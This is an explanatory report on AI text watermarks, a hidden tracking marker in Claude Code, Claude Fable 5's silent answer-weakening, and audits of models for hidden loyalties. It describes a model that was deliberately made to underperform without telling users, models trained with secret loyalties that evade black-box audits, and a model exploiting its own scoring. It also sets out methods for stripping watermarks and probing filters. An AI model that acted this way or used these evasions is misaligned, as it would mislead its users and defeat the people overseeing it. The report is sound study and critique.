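Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. By early December 2026, its list of marked models had 19 entries, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. The mark may be missing from the output of six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

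Anthropic says it includes users outside Europe because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region. The machine-learning writer Raschka found this puzzling, since the software adds the mark while generating text and could presumably switch it off for those users. Someone replied that a provider can't know where a text will end up, so marking everything is the only reliable way to comply. OpenAI later limited its default watermark to the EU, so Anthropic's choice was evidently not the only option.

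Some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the programming site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

According to Anthropic, a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that the mark would also flag text Claude had only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a publisher could print a fully AI-written article without a label. The point about proofreading is the weaker of the two, because if Claude corrects only a few commas, nearly all the words are the author's and there may be too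 little of the mark to detect.

A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short for the detector to find a watermark, or it may come from another company's model that uses a different key. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that someone could have Claude write a whole piece, swap in some synonyms and still get a negative result.

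False alarms matter too, even when they are rare. If a university tested 10,000 essays that students had written without AI, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the rate for Claude's detector. A fair investigator would therefore treat a positive result as a reason to look at drafts or talk to the student, not as proof of cheating.

### What Google and OpenAI do

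Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Information Age reports that the company uses SynthID on most of the text, images, audio and video its models generate.

OpenAI took longer. It had built a text watermark by 2024 but held it back, partly because even a low false-alarm rate would produce many wrong accusations at its scale. It also worried about people who rely on AI to write in a second language. In October 2026 it announced a new method called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

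| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method for text | Version of SynthID-Text | SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Which text carries it | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Gemini, since 2024 | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, from autumn 2026; elsewhere, only if a developer switches it on |
| Who can check text | Approved organisations | Professionals on a waiting list, as of May 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

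textGrain tries to fix a side effect of earlier methods. If the key settles every close choice, a model that gets the same question twice tends to give similar answers. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), OpenAI's method leaves some of the choice to real chance, within a set budget. This keeps the answers more varied but leaves a weaker signal.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own finding that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, and its detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. We can't conclude that textGrain is twice as good as SynthID-Text, because the two tests used different models, texts and detectors. But OpenAI's result suggests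 that a fairly modest rewrite can defeat a watermark that works well on unedited text.

### Content Credentials

When Claude creates a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, Anthropic's software attaches a signed note that Claude made or processed it. The signature also covers a short code computed from the file, so a forger can't simply move the note to another file.

Content Credentials use one key to sign a file and another to check it, so Anthropic's public file checker does not help forgers. Publishing the key to Anthropic's text watermark would help them.

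The note is easily lost, for example when someone saves the picture in another format, so a missing note proves nothing. OpenAI has attached such notes to images since 2024. Since May 2026 it has also put a SynthID watermark in the pixels, and this watermark can remain after the note is lost. Anyone can check OpenAI's images and audio with a public tool.

Claude's credential contains no information about the user, but the format can hold such information. Whether a signed note works as a presence mark or an identity mark therefore depends on what a company writes in it.

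### Effects on quality and safeguards

Many users feared that the watermark would make Claude's writing or code worse. The largest test of SynthID-Text used about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Dathathri and colleagues found that the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, and neither was statistically significant. In a smaller study, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

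Google ran both tests itself, but the independent results for prose are similar. Nemecek and colleagues generated three answers to each of 500 questions: one with the watermark, one without it, and a second unmarked answer with a different random starting point. An AI judge that compared the marked and unmarked answers preferred the marked ones 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama. The watermark changed the prose no more than a new random starting point did.

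The fear that watermarks make code worse has slightly more support. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's programs passed their tests about equally often with the watermark (61.8%) and without it (61.4%). Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, which was more than chance would readily explain. That drop in one small model is a reason to test Claude Code, but it is weak evidence of how Claude performs. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it has published no figures. It could settle the matter by releasing matched outputs with and without the watermark.

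A watermark could affect more than average quality. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* that researchers had found watermarking could change a model's behaviour and make it less secure.

This could happen, for example, because of how the tournament changes probabilities. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses a dangerous request, and it normally complies 5% of the time. In a one-round tournament, a seed that favours the complying word raises this rate to 9.75%, while a seed that favours refusal lowers it to 0.25%. The average over many seeds is still 5%. But the same key and preceding words always give the same seed, so an attacker who found a favourable wording could use it repeatedly.

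This is a reason to test a model's safeguards with the watermark on, as users will encounter it, because neither the thumbs-up ratings nor the programming tests would reveal such a problem. It doesn't show that Claude or Gemini has become less safe, since real refusals rarely depend on one word and companies often also use separate filters.

### Who can check a text

Anthropic's text detector is available to eligible regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output also qualify. Most people whom a result could harm do not. A university could test a student's essay, but the student could not run the same test before submitting the essay, or afterwards to contest the result.

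Stellman (2026) also notes, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people cannot test for the mark. Google's checking portal opened in May 2025 but still had a waiting list a year later, according to the blogger mvidmar. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations*, Byrne (2026) reported for EUobserver on 2 December that big technology companies were struggling to let people check texts. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

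Anyone with a blue lamp and EFF's published guide can read the dots on a page printed on a DocuColor, but only approved organisations can check a paragraph for Claude's watermark.

The companies have a reasonable security argument for this. Someone with unlimited access to a detector could change a few words, test the text again and repeat until the mark disappeared. An attacker could also adjust a human-written text until the detector wrongly attributed it to Claude. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) built both kinds of attack and proposed a compromise. The company would mark text with two keys and let the public test for only one. In a dispute, it would test for both. Text forged with the help of the public detector would usually fail the private test, and access to that detector made removing the mark only slightly easier.

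*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes between letting the public detect a mark and letting the public verify who made it. If the public test also reveals how to create the mark, a positive result no longer proves where the text came from. Content Credentials avoid this problem by using a pair of keys, and researchers are trying to give text the same protection.

Even if every detector were open to the public, checking a text would still be awkward. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each with its own key. A reader who wanted to check one post would have to try 100 detectors. A shared service that passed the text to all of them would solve this, but the roughly 190 organisations that have signed the EU code don't have one.

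### From presence to identity

To identify an account, a mark has to carry a number. With 30 bits, a company could distinguish 2³⁰ accounts, or about 1.07 billion.

A simple method would divide a text into 30 blocks and write one bit in each. The software would favour words marked by the key to write a 1, and the other words to write a 0. *PIVOT* (2026) also gives each bit its own block. Every bit has to be right, so a detector that read each bit correctly 99% of the time would recover the whole number from only 74% of texts. For this reason *ArcMark* (2026), which mentions identifying the user as one purpose of such marks, judges methods by how often they recover the entire message.

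A mark can also carry less information in predictable text. *QuantileMark* (2026) shows that a word with probability p can carry at most −log₂ p bits of the hidden number. "Calm", with a probability of 0.6, can carry at most 0.74 bits, and a word with a probability of 0.99 can carry almost none. Choices like the one between "calm" and "still" carry at most 0.97 bits on average, so even a perfect method would need about 31 of them to carry 30 bits.

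Recent methods are getting close to practical use. *WeaveMark* (2026) spreads the number over the whole text and uses an error-correcting code. It recovered a 32-bit number exactly from 48% of 100-token passages, 76% of 150-token passages and 89% of 200-token passages. The best rival method recovered it from 17% of 200-token passages. A long email could be enough to identify one account among four billion if nobody had edited it. The remaining 11% of 200-token passages are a serious problem, because a wrongly decoded number might belong to someone else.

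An identity mark could also record something about the conversation. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) describes image models trained to hide a message in a picture only when the user has written a certain phrase. In one test the phrase was "I like antifa", and a detector could tell the resulting pictures from the others almost perfectly. The experiment used images, which can hold far more hidden data than text, and assumed an attacker had tampered with the model. It still shows that a hidden mark could expose a person's political opinions without containing a name.

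There is no public evidence that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI puts an identifier in its text watermark. Google's published method does not embed a number. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds the mark, and Anthropic says neither its mark nor its key reveals anything about users. Anthropic's statement does not cover the separate hidden marker in Claude Code, its programming tool.

Text without a hidden number could still be traced to a customer. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a company could give each customer a different key and later check which key fits the text. Each text would look like it had an ordinary presence mark.

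Identifying which of many keys marked a text would take a longer passage than testing for a single key. With a billion keys, a result that occurs by chance once in 90,000 tries would produce about 11,000 false matches. If the passage were 400 words long instead of 200 and 65% of its words were still marked, the z-score would rise to 6 and the expected number of false matches would fall to about one. Trying a billion keys on every text would be wasteful, but a company with a few thousand business customers could easily try one key for each.

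An auditor could settle the question by checking how many keys a company has and how it assigns them. Auditors already check keys this way in other industries, but no accredited body does it for AI watermarks.

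## Hidden signals and silent limits in Claude, 2026

Anthropic marks Claude's text because a European law requires it. Earlier the same summer, users had objected to two other hidden features in its products. Claude Code, its programming tool, was adding a secret mark to some requests, and Claude Fable 5 was built to give weakened answers on certain subjects without notifying users. Anthropic chose both features itself, and there is no public evidence that any government required either.

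### The marker in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer, where it can read files, run commands and change code. With each request to the model, it sends a system prompt that includes a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The requests normally go straight to Anthropic, but a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL lets the user choose a different server. Some companies use this setting to send their staff's requests through their own servers. It is also used by customers of resellers, which sell access to Claude through accounts the resellers control.

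*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) published the code that altered the date line for some of these users. The code did nothing if the setting was empty or pointed to Anthropic's server. Otherwise, it checked whether the server's address was on a list of domains, whether the address contained a keyword linked to a Chinese AI lab, such as "deepseek", and whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi.

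The answers to the first two questions selected one of four characters that look like apostrophes, and the third selected a hyphen or a slash for the date. Four apostrophes times two date formats give eight versions of the line, or three bits:

| Server's address | Other time zone | Shanghai or Urumqi time |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Today's date is 2026-06-30 | Today's date is 2026/06/30 |
| Listed domain | Today’s date is 2026-06-30 | Today’s date is 2026/06/30 |
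| AI-lab keyword | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30 | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30 |
| Both | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30 | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30 |

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai uses a server at api.moonshot.ai. The address matches both the listed domain moonshot.ai and the keyword "moonshot", so Claude Code sends the version at the bottom right. A programmer in Chicago who uses an employer's private server probably matches nothing, so Claude Code sends the version at the top left. That is the ordinary line everyone else sends, so it carries no mark.

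Most users were therefore unaffected. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) described a tracker of Claude Code users in China, but a Chinese time zone alone did not trigger it. Someone in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic sent the normal line, but a German company's Shanghai office would have sent slashes if it used its own server, even with a legitimate account. The domain list also included every address ending in .cn and many resellers.

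The three bits described a connection without naming anyone. But the same part of the prompt could include the user's email address in plain text, so whoever received a marked request might also learn who sent it.

Anthropic disguised the two lists, which held about 147 domains and 11 keywords according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*. It combined each character's number with 91 using "exclusive or", the operation that Clipper's designers used to split keys. The letter "d", for example, is number 100, which becomes 63, a question mark, and repeating the operation turns it back into "d". The result was then encoded in base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. The disguise offered no real protection, since the program also contained the number 91 and the steps for decoding the lists, but anyone who searched the file for "deepseek" would have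 found nothing.

According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 was the first to expose the feature and traced it to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. The release notes did not mention the feature. Thereallo published the code on 30 June, and the security researcher Adnane Khan independently confirmed it in three recent versions.

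Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, then called the marker "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while. Anthropic released a version without it on 1 July and again did not mention this in the public list of changes.

Some reports give other dates and causes. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* puts the launch in June, which can't be right if the code was already in the April version. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests the marker may have been a response to a US government order of 12 June suspending foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, but the marker was more than two months old by then.

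### Whether the marker had to be secret

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how AI labs get around this restriction by buying access from resellers. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The marker could help because it was part of the prompt. If a reseller forwarded a customer's request to Anthropic, the odd apostrophe went with it, and Anthropic could see that an apparently normal account was serving a reseller's customers. Anthropic received nothing if the server sent the request to another company's model instead.

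Thereallo thought the purpose made sense but objected to the secrecy. In Thereallo's view, Anthropic could have sent the same information in a labelled field, explained it in the documentation and listed it in the release notes. The risk that a reseller would delete a labelled field is a fair reason to hide the mark's format, but not to hide that Claude Code checks for resellers. Anthropic could have announced the check and kept the details to itself, as it later did with the key to its text watermark.

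An announcement would have prompted some resellers to look for the mark. But Thereallo pointed out that they could already defeat it by changing a server's name or a computer's time zone, so the secrecy was most useful against careless resellers. It also gave Anthropic's customers a reason to doubt the company's other statements about privacy. That harm seems to outweigh the benefit, since Anthropic's tool has access to customers' files.

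Outsiders still can't tell how well the experiment worked. By 7 July Anthropic had published no detailed account of it, according to Malwarebytes. Nothing in the published code changed Claude's answers, but the code shows only what happened on the user's computer, not what Anthropic did with marked requests once they arrived.

### Alibaba and the Chinese warning

The Chinese technology company Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code from 10 July, as an insider confirmed in Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). An internal memo, which Belanger quotes from the South China Morning Post, cited "back-door risks" and put the tool on a list of high-risk software.

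Alibaba was probably concerned about more than privacy. On 24 June Anthropic had accused it of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, as Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's rules already barred Chinese companies from using Claude, and the marker made it more likely that Anthropic would catch Alibaba breaking them. An anonymous source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal trouble if that happened.

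On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a serious "backdoor" in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Li and Chen reported for Reuters that, according to the database, the tool sent users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent. The database advised users to uninstall those versions or upgrade.

The agency was right about consent, but the rest of its warning goes beyond what the published code shows. The marker's only location information was one bit about the computer's time zone, and the marker itself contained no personal identifier. It only sent information out, so it wasn't a backdoor in the usual sense of a way into a system. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* notes that no public independent audit has shown that the mechanism allowed remote control or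 source code theft. Anthropic described it as an anti-abuse measure, according to AFP's *China warns of security backdoor in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026).

Ordinary users disagreed about how much it mattered. Agentpedia reports that the most popular Reddit thread received about 1,500 upvotes, but only 73% of votes were favourable, which is low for a popular thread. The top comment rightly pointed out that everyday software collects far more, and three bits are very little data. The better complaint is that Claude Code can run commands on its users' machines, so they need to know that it does nothing in secret.

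### Silent limits in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has extra safeguards for public use. In the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a filter moved a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

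Only the system card, not the announcement, described the silent limit on AI development. Its examples of limited work were the systems that prepare a model's first round of training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

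Anthropic listed three ways to weaken an answer: changing the prompt before it reached the model, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers) to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training that alters only part of the model. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning. Anthropic treated these failures as a possible sign of distress in the model and found no increase in them in the version it released. The released version presumably weakened answers more smoothly, which would have made the weakening harder for users to notice.

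The company expected the affected requests, about 0.03% of traffic, to come from fewer than one organisation in 1,000. It imposed the limits because Fable might help rival developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The company's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

Critics found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's, as Goldman reported. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions users who feared they had paid for a model that wasn't doing what they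 expected.

When Anthropic gave way, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and kept the limit but made it visible. Claude's apps now handle requests that fall under the limit as they handle those about biology or cybersecurity. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have another model respond instead.

A spokesperson warned that the change might cause more false alarms, meaning harmless requests that a filter wrongly flags. One user soon reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and said the answers were good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. Anthropic has not said how much the rate of false alarms rose. In its revised system card, it says only that the filter should not affect most AI research, and promises to make the filter more precise.

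### The case for silence

The best argument for a silent limit is that an abuser can learn from a visible refusal what the filter has detected. Suppose a request contains 16 technical terms and one of them triggers the filter. The abuser can send half the terms, see whether the system refuses, and keep halving the group that contains the trigger. Four attempts are enough to find the term, which the abuser can then replace. Real filters classify a request by its overall meaning, so probing them takes longer, but each refusal still reveals something about the filter. Companies restrict access to their watermark detectors for the same reason.

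A company that shows its refusals therefore has to make its filter harder to get around, usually by blocking a wider range of requests, which catches more innocent people. Anthropic gave this explanation when it reversed the policy, in a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It said that invisible safeguards could be narrower, so it could release Fable quickly with very few false alarms.

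This is a serious argument, because a silent limit that affects three requests in 10,000 might disturb fewer people than a visible one that affects thirty. But Anthropic's own choices weaken it. The company used visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, where a successful abuser could do at least as much harm, so it evidently thought they could work there despite the extra false alarms. Keeping the limit on AI development silent mainly saved time.

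Hiding the limits may also do little to stop the best-equipped abusers. A rival laboratory could run the code that Fable wrote, compare it with code from other models and notice that Fable did unusually badly on some tasks. The laboratory might struggle to prove why without access to the unrestricted model, but it could switch to another one. A student with only one disappointing answer could not make that comparison.

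### False alarms that nobody can report

When a visible filter makes a mistake, the user can complain. Timothy Lee asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after its release, and the question triggered a downgrade. By the time he published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* in Understanding AI, the model answered it normally. We don't know whether a complaint led to the change.

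With a silent limit, users know whether their requests were innocent but not whether the filter flagged them. Anthropic could check a sample of flagged requests, but its staff would have to guess the purpose of each one, and safety research can look much like the development of a new model. The company's claim of "very few false positives" may have been correct, but its users had no way to test it.

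Anthropic could also expand the limit without anyone outside the company noticing. If it had widened the filter from 0.03% of requests to 0.3%, users would have seen only a few more poor answers, which they might have blamed on a bug or a badly worded question. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code made it worse. Silent limits would make such complaints even harder to investigate, because deliberate weakening would be another possible cause.

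Silent limits can also mislead researchers who test models. Suppose Fable normally solves 60% of a set of 100 programming tasks, but a silent limit applies to 20 of them and halves its success rate there. It would solve 48 of the other 80 and 6 of the limited 20, for a total of 54. A researcher unaware of the limit would report 54% as the model's ability, although that figure partly reflects Anthropic's policy.

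A visible fallback allows a more honest test result, because readers can see when a score belongs partly to another model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Anthropic reported that Fable scored 84.3% and that 20.9% of its attempts triggered a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8. Mythos scored 88% without those safeguards. The 20.9% figure also shows how often visible filters can interrupt technical work.

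The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally sympathised with Anthropic's aims, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company had counted only the people its silent limit affected, and not those who would suspect it was affecting them. A silent limit on 0.03% of requests might make users suspicious of 3% of them. He thought that openly moving ten times as many requests to Opus would be less disruptive, since everyone else could trust the answers they got. His 3% figure was illustrative, but the reasoning is sound.

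Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways users can't see, because training shapes what a model will say. But training affects the model that everyone uses, so outsiders can test it and compare their results. Anthropic's silent limit would have weakened the model only for requests that a hidden filter picked out, which would have made such tests much harder to interpret.

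### Documented but invisible

Anthropic did not document the Claude Code marker anywhere users could be expected to find it, and the marker stayed in the program for about three months, until people took the program apart. Fable's silent limits were invisible in use, but Anthropic had documented them on page 13 of the system card. They lasted about a day because a few people read that page and told others.

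Even so, the undocumented marker probably did less harm to the people it affected than Fable's limits did. As far as anyone has shown, a programmer whose request carried an odd apostrophe still got Claude's best answer, so a sentence in the release notes would have dealt with most objections to the marker. Disclosure was not enough for Fable's limits, because they changed the answer itself.

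## Required behaviours inside an AI model, and whether outsiders can find them

Users found the marker in Claude Code because the program ran on their own computers, where they could inspect its code. Most leading AI models run on a company's servers, and outsiders see only the answers. If a government required a model to behave in a certain way, outsiders' chances of noticing would depend largely on where the company had implemented the behaviour.

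### Where a required behaviour could sit

A company could train the behaviour into the model itself. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and nobody can read a rule from those numbers the way a programmer reads a line of code. If the company publishes the weights, every copy includes the behaviour, but outsiders can at least run the model privately, question it as often as they like and study its internal calculations.

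An instruction in the system prompt is far easier to understand, but outsiders can read it only if the company publishes it or someone leaks it. The company can also change the prompt quickly or send different prompts to different customers, so a published version doesn't prove what a particular user received.

A separate filter can check requests or answers and block, replace or reroute some of them, as Fable 5's silent limits did. Filters sometimes leave clues, such as an error message, or an answer that the model gives on a private computer but not on the company's website. The surrounding software can also log a conversation or forward it to someone without changing the answer. If that software runs on the company's servers, the user has nothing to examine.

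### Political content in Chinese models

The best-documented state requirement is in China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The rules are public, but a user who gets an evasive answer may not know that the rules influenced it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but recommended official channels instead when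 the cities were Chinese.

The models also refused requests to help organise people more often (59.7%) than requests to help express an opinion (32.6%), even when the activity supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together to act.

The law is probably at least part of the cause of these refusals. It requires this kind of restriction, and the gap between refusal rates for requests about China and about the foreign country was much wider in the Chinese models than in the American ones. But the results don't prove that the law caused the refusals. American models also refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign country, although no Chinese regulator supervises their makers. Training data or a company's general caution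 could explain part of the pattern.

Chinese companies' models differ in how they handle politically sensitive topics. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reviewed 128 answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen, Alibaba's model, gave the official framing in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek in 78%, while GLM, another Chinese model, tended to answer accurately. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of those involving criticism of China. The test covered 19 models from several countries, and for ten of them the gap between these two rates was less than 10 percentage points.

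An audit that counted only refusals would miss evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models evaded 23% of the political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

The restrictions seem to operate both inside the model and in filters around it. Qwen's online service sometimes returns a "data inspection failed" error instead of an answer, which suggests a filter outside the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 persist across languages and carry over to models distilled from it, so the company must have trained at least some of them into the model. Someone who downloads R1 avoids the company's filters but still gets the restrictions trained into the model. A country's content rules can therefore affect users abroad over whom it has no power.

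Published weights also let researchers look for the cause. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal calculations of different models and isolated a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 linked to agreement with the Chinese government. Outsiders could not do this with a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

### Reporting users, singling them out and favouring one party

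No AI model is known to secretly report its users to the authorities because a government required it. A company could do the reporting without involving the model, by searching the conversations on its servers and sending some to the police. The model's answers would be the same, so testing it would not reveal the practice. Outsiders would have to learn of it from an employee, a court case or a published rule.

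No known government order makes a model secretly give certain people worse answers either. Some differences between users are open and harmless, such as OpenAI's text watermark, which is on by default only in the EU. Anyone can check whether a model's answers change with the language by asking the same question in two languages. A difference that depended on a person's account would be harder to find, because that person would need to compare answers with someone else.

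A model has a secret loyalty if someone trained it to favour one party without telling its users. The closest thing to a public case is Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites an incident of this kind as a reason to study the problem. But xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. No government was involved, and a model can develop this kind of behaviour without anyone ordering it.

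Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, looked for ten kinds of covert influence in public models, including commercial and political manipulation. For each category, they gave three models five prompts designed to bring out the behaviour, and every model produced at least one example. In one, a small DeepSeek model asked to choose between two makes of car wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet or Dongfeng", which may well have been a random error by a weak model. The examples show that such answers occur but don't establish that anyone intended them.

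A state would have the means to demand that an AI model be secretly loyal to it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the US executive branch buys AI models and grants or withholds export licences for AI chips. It also runs every official body now able to test models for hidden loyalties, so it is poorly placed to look for loyalty to itself. The paper describes a conflict of interest but offers no evidence that an administration has asked for a hidden loyalty.

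### Why printers were easier

The people who decoded Xerox's dots had plenty of samples, because every colour page carried the pattern and volunteers could print more. People could see the dots without knowing what they meant.

A hidden behaviour in a model may appear only in rare circumstances. If it affects one conversation in 10,000, a hobbyist who holds 1,000 random conversations has less than a 10% chance of encountering it, and might not recognise it, since a model's answers vary anyway. If the behaviour depends on something the hobbyist never mentions, even a million conversations will not reveal it.

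Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit a particular politician. The main versions did this in about 70% of the intended situations and in at most one in 40 similar conversations where the right conditions were missing.

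The auditors could question the models but not look inside them. Some knew only that a model might have a hidden aim, others knew that it might have a secret loyalty, and others also knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. These auditors used five methods of questioning and did not find the loyalty in any of about 3,150 answers from seven trained models. When auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the best method found the loyalty in 17% of answers from one model, and most methods found it in few or none. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also failed to find the loyalty when it wasn't given the politician's name.

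The politician's name was more useful than the trigger, which suggests that auditors should start with a list of parties who might want a model's loyalty. Lamerton and Roger considered testing every combination of possible beneficiary and trigger, but they call this prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list. Testing 50 beneficiaries with 40 triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 40,000 conversations. A rich company or a government could probably afford that, but the search would still fail if the right pair was not on the list.

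Their results may not apply to every secret loyalty. The models were small by current standards, and the behaviour was less reliable in conversations unlike those in training, so the auditors may have missed it partly because it often failed to appear. A government that wanted to influence millions of people would also need the behaviour to appear often, which would make it easier to find. A narrow loyalty is most dangerous where a few conversations matter a great deal, as in military planning.

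### False alarms

Using another AI model to read millions of answers and flag the suspicious ones may not solve the problem of rarity, because such judges make mistakes. Srivastav and colleagues tested ten of them on a set in which half the answers contained an obvious manipulation. When GPT-4.1 was told which kind to look for, it missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Without that hint, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. Among the other judges, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% but raised few false alarms, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 66%.

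These error rates become far more serious when manipulation is rare. The share of flagged answers that really are manipulative is

precision = (T × p) / (T × p + F × (1 − p))

where p is the share of all answers that are manipulative, T is the share of those that the judge catches, and F is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 answers are manipulative and the judge is GPT-4.1 without the hint. It catches 80 of them but also flags about 19,000 harmless answers, so only one flag in about 240 is correct. A human auditor could not check them all.

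Better judges would help, and these are no longer the best available. Srivastav and colleagues also tried the newer GPT-5.4, which cut false alarms from 19% to 10% but missed 27% of manipulations instead of 20%. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless answers would raise about 1,000 false alarms while finding at most 100 real cases.

Auditors can partly avoid this problem by comparing groups of answers instead of judging each one. Liu and colleagues could change the country and count how often the refusals changed, so they did not need to decide whether any single refusal was political. The same method could show whether a model favours one company or treats one group of users worse. It requires someone to suspect the right country, company or group first.

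### Audits that look inside

An early experiment suggested that access to a model and its training data makes a hidden aim much easier to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in 2025, four teams investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring system. The three teams with this access found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

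Newer tests have given less clear results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and avoided admitting to it. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

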